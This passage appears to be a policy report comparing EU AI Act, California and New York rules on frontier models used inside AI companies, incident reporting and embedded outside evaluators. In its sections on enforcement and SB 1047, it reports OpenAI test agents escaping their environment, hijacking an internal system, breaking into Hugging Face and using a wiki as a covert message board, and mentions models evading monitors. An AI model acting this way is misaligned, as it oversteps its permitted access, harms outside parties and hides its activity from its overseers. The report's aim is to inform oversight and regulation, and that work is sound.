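- If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
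- The duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

The order suggests a rule, an exception and a limit on the exception. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes this view, allowing the exception only for models without systemic risk. If that is right, no frontier developer can use the exception for its best models.

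A company could answer that "relevant obligations" means only those that already apply, so the last sentence brings no new model into scope. Later guidance gives this answer some support. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include, as one example of placing a model on the market, using it internally for work that is "essential" to supplying others with a product or service, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. The example does not mention systemic risk, although it would have been the obvious place to do so if the Commission still thought that all internal use of models with systemic risk counted.

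Much therefore depends on which processes are "essential". The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the example but, like the guidelines, does not define the word. A company whose model writes most of the code in its products would struggle to argue that this work is inessential. A model that screens job applicants in Dublin affects their rights. A company could much more easily argue that a prototype used by a few researchers falls outside the example, at least until their results go into a product.

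The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that disagrees with them may have to argue its case in court.

### Apollo Research's four routes

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), a co-author of Stix's at Apollo Research, argues in detail for covering internal use. He gives four ways the Act could apply to it but accepts that the question is open. Apollo Research's summary of his memorandum, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), also concedes that internal models are "not obviously within the scope".

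The AI Act most naturally applies to internal use when a company puts a system into service for its own use, as a developer does when it gives an internal coding agent to its staff in Paris. The European Commission's help desk for the Act considers that an AI agent will typically be a system, because it usually has an interface. But on its own, this basis covers only the system, not the underlying model, and most of the Act's heavier duties on systems concern high-risk uses such as recruitment. A developer would normally have few duties for a coding agent. It could also avoid the Act on this basis by withholding the agent from its European offices.

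Pistillo also considers a broad reading of "placing on the market", which would cover models directly. The Commission's guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 EU regulation uses a similar phrase to include goods for use in a trader's own business. A company might therefore place a model on the market by giving it to its own staff. But people don't ordinarily say that a company markets a product it keeps. Pistillo admits that this reading would remove most of the difference between the two triggers, and a court would be reluctant to make one of them nearly redundant. He cites the mention of internal processes in the Commission's guidelines as support, but leaves out the conditions about essential services and people's rights. With those conditions, the guidelines support only a narrower version of his argument.

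The Act also applies to "deployers", organisations based or located in the EU that use an AI system under their own authority. Pistillo thinks that a developer that built its system in California could still count as a deployer if its European staff use it. But the duties to notify the Commission about general-purpose models, assess their systemic risk and report incidents involving them fall on providers, so a company covered only as a deployer would have none of these duties.

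Finally, the Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use a system's output inside it. This route, too, covers systems but not models. Suppose a developer in San Francisco automates some of its research with an internal system and sends the results to colleagues in Munich. Pistillo thinks this could be enough for the Act to apply. That reading would stop companies from escaping the Act by keeping the system abroad, but its limits are unclear, since one email containing AI-written code might bring a whole foreign system under EU law.

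Pistillo therefore needs recital 97 to extend his argument from the system to the model. A model is of little use to staff without tools and permissions, so a developer has to build it into a system. Once staff start using that system, he argues, the model inside it counts as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper accept this argument and conclude that the Act would cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside companies. The argument also avoids the odd result that the Act could cover an internal system built on a narrow, specialised model without applying its model duties to a far more capable one.

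The strongest objection to Pistillo's argument is the next sentence of recital 97, which exempts purely internal processes. Pistillo addresses it only in a footnote. He could overcome it by relying on the recital's sentence about systemic risk, but his case would then rest on two sentences of a recital, while the article itself covers only models placed on the market. He rejects a different recital, on research, because it conflicts with an article. A court could still side with him if it decided that recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means rather than adding to it. His case is strongest for a frontier model that does much of a company's work in the EU, and weakest for one that only researchers in California use.

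### The exemptions for research

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". An AI company might claim that this exclusion covers automating its own research. Pistillo disagrees, because recital 25 separates scientific research from product-oriented research, and using a model to help build the next commercial model is product-oriented. A company would also rarely develop a general-purpose model for only one purpose.

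Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law to decide which research the AI exemption covers. That law treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it has a separate category for research aimed at developing products. By analogy, the AI exemption would cover small, contained experiments, such as training a model with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety training removes it, but not a search for more efficient ways to use the company's chips.

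The analogy is weak on size, as Pistillo recognises, because the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific. EU data protection law also interprets scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work and technological development, and a company could cite that law to claim a wider exemption. It is also unclear whether the exemption applies when a company puts a general-purpose model into a system it built only for science, because Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models" and it might be enough for either one to qualify.

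Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo thinks this exemption ends when staff start using the system for their work. But training, testing and internal use overlap in practice. Anthropic kept training Mythos Preview while its employees used early versions, and a company in that position could describe much of the use as testing. It could also argue that, for a model, the exemption lasts until release, since a model cannot be put into service under Article 2(1)(a).

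The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text of the Act published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. An accidental escape from a closed test, like OpenAI's in July, probably doesn't count as real-world testing, because OpenAI had not meant to test its agents outside the closed environment.

The exclusion in Article 3(63) has a similar problem. Recital 97 limits it to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so a model that also answers customers' emails would not qualify. But the article itself omits "sole", so a company could claim the exclusion for a model that does some research and some ordinary work.

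### What a company owes before release

These disputes matter less when a company plans to release its model in the EU. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the 10^25 threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts and to notify it then if the estimate meets the threshold. The Commission could therefore know about a model months before any employee used it. In the Californian example above, the state first learned of the model 58 days after staff had started using it.

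A notification reveals little, however. The company has to report the estimated amount of computing, to two significant figures, and explain how it arrived at the estimate. The Commission expects information about capabilities only if the company argues that the model should not count as having systemic risk. The notification does not have to cover internal use.

It also isn't clear whether a company must notify the Commission of a model it will never release. The Commission's FAQ describes the duty in one place as applying when a provider is "developing a model with systemic risk", but elsewhere refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". OpenAI could have relied on the second wording to avoid notifying the Commission of its internal-only prototype.

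Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, protect the models from attack and report serious incidents. The Commission's guidelines call for continuous risk assessment throughout a model's life, which begins with the main training run. The Commission treats anything the provider later develops from that run as the same model. This could close a gap in California's law, because if a company removes a model's safeguards for its staff, that version still counts as the model it sells to the public. If OpenAI developed its prototype from the same run as a released model, the Commission could treat the prototype as already on the market.

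The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply with Article 55. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show that they comply another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security, according to METR, while Meta has not signed the Code. Signatories agree to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risk, which makes it directly relevant to internal use. But companies set their own criteria for what is acceptable. Companies also judge, as Kwon and Casper note, whether a change to the model is large enough to require an updated assessment.

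The model report is the most informative document under the Code. A signatory must send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, just before placing the model on the market. The report must cover the model's architecture, capabilities, tests and safeguards, and explain why the remaining risks are acceptable. It must also describe any use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and the company's plans to develop the model further over the next six months.

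The AI Office could learn a lot about internal use from this report, but by the time it arrives, staff may have been using the model for months. A company that never places the model on the market does not have to send one. In that case, Kwon and Casper point out, the AI Office mainly has the company's safety framework, which describes general processes rather than particular models. The public may see nothing, because signatories must publish a summary of a model report only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

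### Deadlines for serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Code sets more precise deadlines for a first report, which METR lists.

| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
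| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to property, the environment, people's health or their fundamental rights | 15 days |

While an incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must identify the root cause, describe the chain of events and explain what the company has done or recommends doing about it.

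The AI Office counts serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt, including when a model copies its own weights out of the company. But if a model deceives its developer without causing a breach or any other listed harm, no deadline clearly applies.

Kwon and Casper think the Code requires a company to report serious breaches even if it never releases the model. But according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. TNW's view fits the text better, because the Code explains how to comply with Article 55 and cannot extend it. Kwon and Casper themselves accept that the Code covers only models already within the Act's scope.

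OpenAI could therefore argue that it did not have to report the Hugging Face breach to the EU, since most of the agents ran on a model it had never released. But about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale. If OpenAI had placed that model on the EU market, the Commission would probably regard the version under test as the same model. A five-day deadline running from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the breach to its agents, would have ended on 25 July.

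The first report may have been due earlier, by 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. That deadline applies if the takeover of OpenAI's own system, which staff found on 5 July, was a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model on the EU market.

A company can dispute whether EU law covers a model used only internally. If the law applies, the company must assess the risks continuously and report a serious security breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. California's law clearly covers unreleased models but requires less than EU law does. It sets no minimum contents for its summaries, and most incidents are reportable only if they cause injury or enormous damage.

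### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a company to add safeguards or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

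Before August, the Commission had to rely more on persuasion. OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would ensure it received access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began.

The clearest EU response to the incidents of 2026 concerns the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. According to TNW, Regnier confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report, but he would not say when. The date matters because OpenAI officials had reportedly known about the problem for weeks before the news came out. Regnier said companies had to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they planned, and that the Commission remained in close contact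 with OpenAI. The Commission had not announced any enforcement step.

Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy. OpenAI may have filed it because the agents ran on a released model, or as a precaution, so the filing is weak evidence that either thinks the Act covers unreleased models.

The Commission has also begun asking AI labs for security information, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. These requests are not findings that a company has broken the law. But if the Commission asks about an unreleased model, a company that wants to withhold the answer may have to argue openly that the Act doesn't apply, and a court could then decide whether it does.

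## Why do most rules attach to release?

Most duties begin at release partly because lawmakers modeled them on product law, under which a company owes duties to the public only once it puts a product on the market. Political bargaining also played a part. Legislators in California and New York passed bills that covered a company's own use of its models, but neither took effect in that form. Companies and lawmakers also gave reasons, some of them good, for not regulating research.

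### Rules borrowed from product law

Most of the law on kettles starts when someone sells one, which makes sense because a faulty kettle does little harm in the factory. Kwon and Casper argue that AI law has inherited three assumptions from rules like these: development ends before deployment begins, the risks come from use outside the company, and duties start when the product enters the market. The influence is clearest in the EU, where the AI Act takes the phrase "placing on the market" from product rules.

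Internal models don't fit these assumptions. A company can use a model for its work while still training it, and the model can harm outsiders without ever being offered for sale. Kwon and Casper identify three resulting gaps in the law.

Some legislation is unclear in scope. One example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. But the bill enforces this by banning deployment, which it defines as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company that used a model only for its own research could refuse a request without being affected by the ban.

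Another gap is that companies assess a model at fixed points while it keeps changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company may not have had to disclose anything because it judged each change too small to count. Released products tend to change in larger, less frequent steps because customers want a stable version.

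Regulators also lack information. They normally establish that a law covers a company, demand its records and then check whether it has complied. With an internal model, they may be unable to establish coverage, because it depends on how the company trained and uses the model, and they have no power to demand that information until they know the law applies. The Department of Energy could not request the weights of a model it did not know existed. The public learned of OpenAI's internal-only prototype only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

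Kwon and Casper also explain why these gaps persist:

- **Use and development overlap.** This happened with Mythos Preview, and it makes a rule that covers only "use" or only "development" hard to apply.
- **Regulators' need for detail conflicts with companies' need for secrecy.** A list of the ways a model had evaded its monitors would help a regulator, but it would also help an attacker who stole it.
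- **Competition discourages good security.** A test network with no service for fetching software packages would have closed the route that OpenAI's agents took, but it would also have been less convenient to use.

Competition better explains why companies don't fix the problem themselves than why lawmakers leave it alone. The product-law explanation is also incomplete. It is Kwon and Casper's interpretation of the final texts, and it fits Europe better than the American states, where legislators had already written bills that applied before release.

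### How California narrowed its bill

In August 2024, the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt at a law on frontier AI. Before training a model, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before using the model "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of it, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put safeguards in place.

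Asking the model to fix a bug in the company's payroll software would have triggered these duties. The developer would also have had to send the attorney general a signed statement about the harms the model might cause, within 30 days of first using it for such work. If SB 1047 had been law and had covered Mythos Preview, the statement would have been due by 26 March 2026, 12 days before Anthropic announced the model.

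Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes by a model, or something comparably grave. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through any of the following:

- a model acting by itself in a way that no user had requested;
- the theft or escape of model weights, or unauthorised access to them;
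- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable critical harm.

A failure of controls could therefore be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

SB 1047 also required an annual independent audit from 2026. Legislators had strengthened this requirement during the summer. Under the June version of the bill, audits would not have started until 2028, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*.

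Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024. Eight of California's members of Congress had urged him to intervene, calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", Mission Local reports. The same committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes his veto message at length. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and lacked an empirical basis. The quoted passage contains no objection to covering internal use, to the definition of an incident, or to audits. The expert group he then appointed reported in June 2025 that policies on internal deployment are "common for high-risk emerging technologies".

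Wiener's second bill, SB 53, started out narrower than his first, and legislators narrowed it further. By mid-2025, according to the California State Assembly, it would have required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, not to maintain the ability to do so. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators had removed independent audits, which by then were due to start in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also made developers' assessments of internal use confidential and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm".

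The last change matters most for incident reporting. Of the four kinds of incident in the final law, only deception of the developer can count without physical injury or enormous damage. The committee's list is strong evidence that legislators narrowed the law deliberately, but it doesn't show who asked for each change. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

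### How New York followed California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE bill in June 2025 with wording closer to SB 1047's. Its definition of "deploy" included "to use a frontier model", with exceptions for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. A developer would have needed a published safety protocol and appropriate safeguards before its staff used a model for ordinary work. It could not have used the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

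Developers would also have had to report incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (quoted in Willkie, 2025). The reportable incidents closely resembled those in SB 1047 and included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

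Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025, but only with agreed amendments. The amending law repealed and replaced the whole article, as the New York State Senate text shows. Much of the replacement came from California, though it kept several of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York's amendments dropped a duty that began with a company's first ordinary use of a model, but they added regular reports on internal use, which the June bill did not require. These reports are the same kind of confidential summary that California requires.

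| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | RAISE, June 2025 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own use treated like release? | Yes, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance | Yes, with similar exceptions | No | No |
| Incidents that count without injury or enormous damage | Several kinds, if the incident "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm | Several kinds, with "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" | Only deception of the developer that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Same as SB 53 |
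| Usual deadline for reporting | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Checks on compliance | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Developer reviews its own protocol every year | Developer reviews its own framework every year | Same as SB 53 |

### Would SB 1047 have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach because there were "multiple state pathways" to trigger it. He had an interest in saying so, since he wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time, but the bill's text mostly supports him.

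What happened fits at least two of the kinds of incident listed in SB 1047, because the agents acted outside their task and OpenAI's controls failed to isolate them. SB 1047's definition of an incident did not require deception or injury and had no exception for evaluations, so OpenAI could not have used several of the arguments available to it under SB 53.

OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Read literally, this means the incident must raise the risk, not just reveal that it was already higher than people had thought. OpenAI could have said that its models were equally dangerous before the attack. The state could have replied that agents with stolen credentials did raise the risk while they were loose on the internet. The state probably had the better argument, because a control failure often matters mainly for what it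 reveals. New York's June wording would have avoided the dispute by requiring only evidence of increased risk, but that bill covered only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which may not have included the prototype.

The 72-hour deadline for reporting the attack would have fallen after OpenAI's public disclosure. An earlier report could have been more useful. The 72 hours started when a developer learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. On 5 July, OpenAI staff found that an internal system had been taken over. If that counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to the attorney general by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting the takeover than for not reporting the attack, because the agents had not yet broken into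 another company.

It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach. Its ban on unreasonably risky use exempted reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was running an evaluation, although the state could have argued that continuing after the warnings was unreasonable. An auditor might not have finished a first review by July. The maximum penalty would have been larger than under SB 53, since a first violation that harmed property could cost up to 10% of the price of the computing used in training, or $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing.

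Nathan Calvin of Encode AI made the more modest claim that the state could have begun setting up mandatory audits and requiring extra precautions. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated" as threats changed. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret it, and Khanna said federal regulation would be better. These comparisons also assume that courts and legislators would have left SB 1047 unchanged for almost two years.

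### The case for leaving research alone

Even SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE exempted evaluation from their rules on use, because a developer has to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous. Kwon and Casper accept that a broad rule could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. The trade groups opposing SB 53 made a related point about its whistleblower provisions, arguing that researchers try things in new settings, where people may disagree about what counts as a risk. These concerns are a good argument against making companies seek permission for each experiment, but a weaker one against making them report a serious failure afterwards, because reporting leaves them free to run the experiment.

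The trade groups also called quarterly summaries of internal use unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from the state. They cited the governor's expert group in support, but in the passage they quoted, the group recommends care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities before anyone has fixed them and accepts that companies can publish general details about risks. That advice supports keeping some information confidential, which legislators had already agreed to do, but it does not show that the state should receive less information.

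The hardest problem is deciding when a test becomes use. Kwon and Casper point out that staff may come to rely on an experimental model gradually, with no single moment at which the company deploys it. The law would cover ordinary research if it drew the line too early, and would let a company call almost anything a test if it drew the line too late. But a company can create a clear starting point, as Anthropic did with its 24-hour block on Mythos Preview. A company that automatically gives staff access to every new snapshot would find it much harder to name a start date.

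### Nuclear power and drug trials

Regulators supervise some industries well before they sell anything. Kwon and Casper give the example of nuclear power, where inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at the plants and can see monitoring data in real time. A reactor can harm neighbours who never buy its electricity, so it is supervised whenever it runs, whether or not its power is sold. Internally deployed AI models pose the same kind of risk to people outside the company.

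The comparison fails on what inspectors would look for. Engineers know the safe limits for a reactor's temperature and pressure, but nobody has agreed on similar limits for a model's tendency to deceive. A reactor also stays in one place and its design changes slowly, while a company can change a model every week and run thousands of copies. An inspector at OpenAI in late June might have seen the same alert as the staff and also mistakenly let the test continue.

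Drug trials are a closer match because they are experiments. Companies have to submit detailed plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before and during testing. A company generally can't give a new drug to people until the FDA has had 30 days to object. The company must report serious and unexpected suspected reactions within 15 days, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. These duties apply even if the drug never goes on sale. Companies still run many trials under these rules, which suggests that early supervision doesn't have to stop research.

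But a drug trial has an obvious starting point, the first dose, and the company normally tests the same compound throughout. An internal model may change while staff are using it and may help to build its successor. The people at risk in a drug trial have also agreed to take part, whereas Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was running a test.

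## What do companies disclose voluntarily, and what should a disclosure contain?

AI companies usually publish general rules for internal use before staff start using a new model, but describe the model itself only at release. Anthropic publishes the most about internal use, and Meta and xAI publish the least. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic has since done this with one evaluator, while OpenAI has granted much narrower access.

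No law specifies in detail what a disclosure about internal use should contain. Two groups of researchers have proposed lists, one organised by type of information and the other by type of threat.

### What five companies publish, and when

A company's frontier AI framework, which California requires, comes first because it applies to every model the company builds.

Google DeepMind makes one of the clearer commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its rule that "large scale internal deployments" can go ahead only after a governance body has found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The rule applies to models that have reached one of the company's "critical capability levels", at which they may pose severe risks. It requires Google DeepMind to make a safety case but not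 to publish it. The same assessment gave the company 10% for explaining its governance structure, because the framework refers to "appropriate" bodies without identifying them.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes similar rules at two other companies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any internal agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 requires the company's risk reports to cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public models. METR also lists published safety policies from Meta and xAI. Outsiders can learn from a framework how a company plans to treat its internal models, but not which models it has.

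Anthropic's risk reports come closest to disclosure during internal use, because the company can publish them before a model launches. It issued one in February 2026 and another in August, but a model's entire period of internal use can fall between two reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The report therefore did not cover Mythos Preview, which staff began using on 24 February. Anthropic published a separate risk update on Mythos Preview in April, the month it announced the model.

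Companies publish system cards at release, and the one for Mythos Preview describes six weeks of internal use in retrospect. Companies also sometimes mention internal use in launch posts. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, it wrote that its researchers had used Codex to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. OpenAI has also published a general account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. Companies publish incident reports too, but some in 2026 came months after the incident.

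| Company | Before internal use | During internal use | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Risk reports in February and August 2026, which can miss the newest model | System card |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | General account of how it monitors coding agents | System card |
| Google DeepMind | Framework with a safety-case rule | No regular report known | Model card |
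| Meta | Safety policy | No regular report known | No detailed account of internal use known |
| xAI | Safety policy | No regular report known | No detailed account of internal use known |

Companies have sometimes shown outside evaluators more than they show the public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. xAI did not take part. METR studied the danger from misaligned AI agents used inside the companies. Charnock and colleagues call the report the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across several companies. METR did the work between 16 February and 16 March and published the results on 19 May, about nine weeks later.

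METR has also checked what companies write about themselves. It found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR thought that a small staff survey with overly coarse questions provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had missed the possibility that research could speed up substantially before full automation. METR (2026) also saw the unredacted text of a different Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and assessed whether the redactions were reasonable, which readers can't do for themselves.

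Tests of the companies' monitoring make a stronger case for outside checks. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from a three-week test at OpenAI with Redwood Research. A company may describe its monitoring honestly and still be wrong about how well it works.

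### The embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can watch how staff train and use a model, whereas most outside evaluators have tested models for short periods without working there. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. In the White House accord later that month, both companies also promised outside audits.

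The first disputes were about publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or carry them to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

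Anthropic's agreement with METR is much closer to what Amodei promised. On 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices, with roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists a few exclusions, including customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers and, in most cases, the architecture of the models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction is excessive.

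Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, the consulting firm, is less independent. In September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before.

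OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is studying whether models try to subvert their developer's control during training, testing or internal use, and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. A second test of OpenAI's monitoring depends on agreeing its scope.
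- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These assessments cover internal use more directly than most earlier outside testing did, but the assessors still have much less access than employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo Research may freely question only employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"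 doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Publication is also restricted. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. Transluce can't share results about internal-only models with the public, which matters most for models that will never have a system card.

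The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that no assessor has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, but he welcomes the assessments as a useful first step. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left OpenAI, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

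Both companies have started to carry out their pledges, but only Anthropic has come close to granting the promised access, and only to METR. It is too early to judge the results at OpenAI, because Apollo Research's four months there run into March 2027.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has also proposed that developers make a safety case before a training run continues. Developers would then assess a model earlier, well before its release and, for some models, before staff start using them. This would suit models that staff use while training is still under way, because the developer would have to reconsider the risks as the model changed.

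Some evidence suggests that OpenAI is preparing safety cases. In passages that thezvi quotes, the company describes the embedded assessments as "complementing our safety cases" and promises to give Transluce safety-case documentation. But sharing documents with one assessor doesn't make them public, and it doesn't show that a weak safety case would stop a training run. A public record of which runs OpenAI had delayed, and why, would be better evidence of that.

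### Four categories of information

Charnock and colleagues at MATS Research use a broader definition of internal deployment than most. It covers any model that a company uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining its core systems, even if customers use the same model. Anthropic's use of Opus 4.6 to summarise the training transcripts of Mythos Preview would count. They reason that a model with access to a company's training systems raises much the same oversight questions whether or not it is also on sale.

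They divide the information into four categories and consider the costs and benefits of disclosing each.

| Category | What a company would disclose | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to released ones and differs from them in ability; scores on tests of AI research; its share of internal computing | Outsiders can follow internal progress and spot new dangers | Competitors may learn the company's strategy and speed up; tests can be expensive |
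| Usage | The model's tasks; how long it works without human direction; how much of its work on training experts review | Outsiders can judge how far an error or sabotage might spread | The company may reveal valuable methods or attract criticism for weak oversight |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards and monitoring; attempts to defeat them; results of alignment tests | Experts can check the safeguards and find weaknesses | Attackers or a misaligned model may learn how to evade them |
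| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; which behaviour staff watch for and how they would respond | Outsiders can judge whether the company would stop a dangerous use | A company may avoid looking for problems that it would have to disclose |

To reduce the drawbacks of disclosure, Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a general summary and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. For example, a company could immediately tell a regulator which family a model belonged to and tell the public after a short delay. This would protect trade secrets better than it would prevent embarrassment, because, as they admit, a regulator could find a company's practices inadequate even if the report were confidential.

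They would start with four disclosures that they think offer large benefits at little cost:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond;
- broadly, how internal models differ in capability from public ones;
- what safeguards apply to internal models;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

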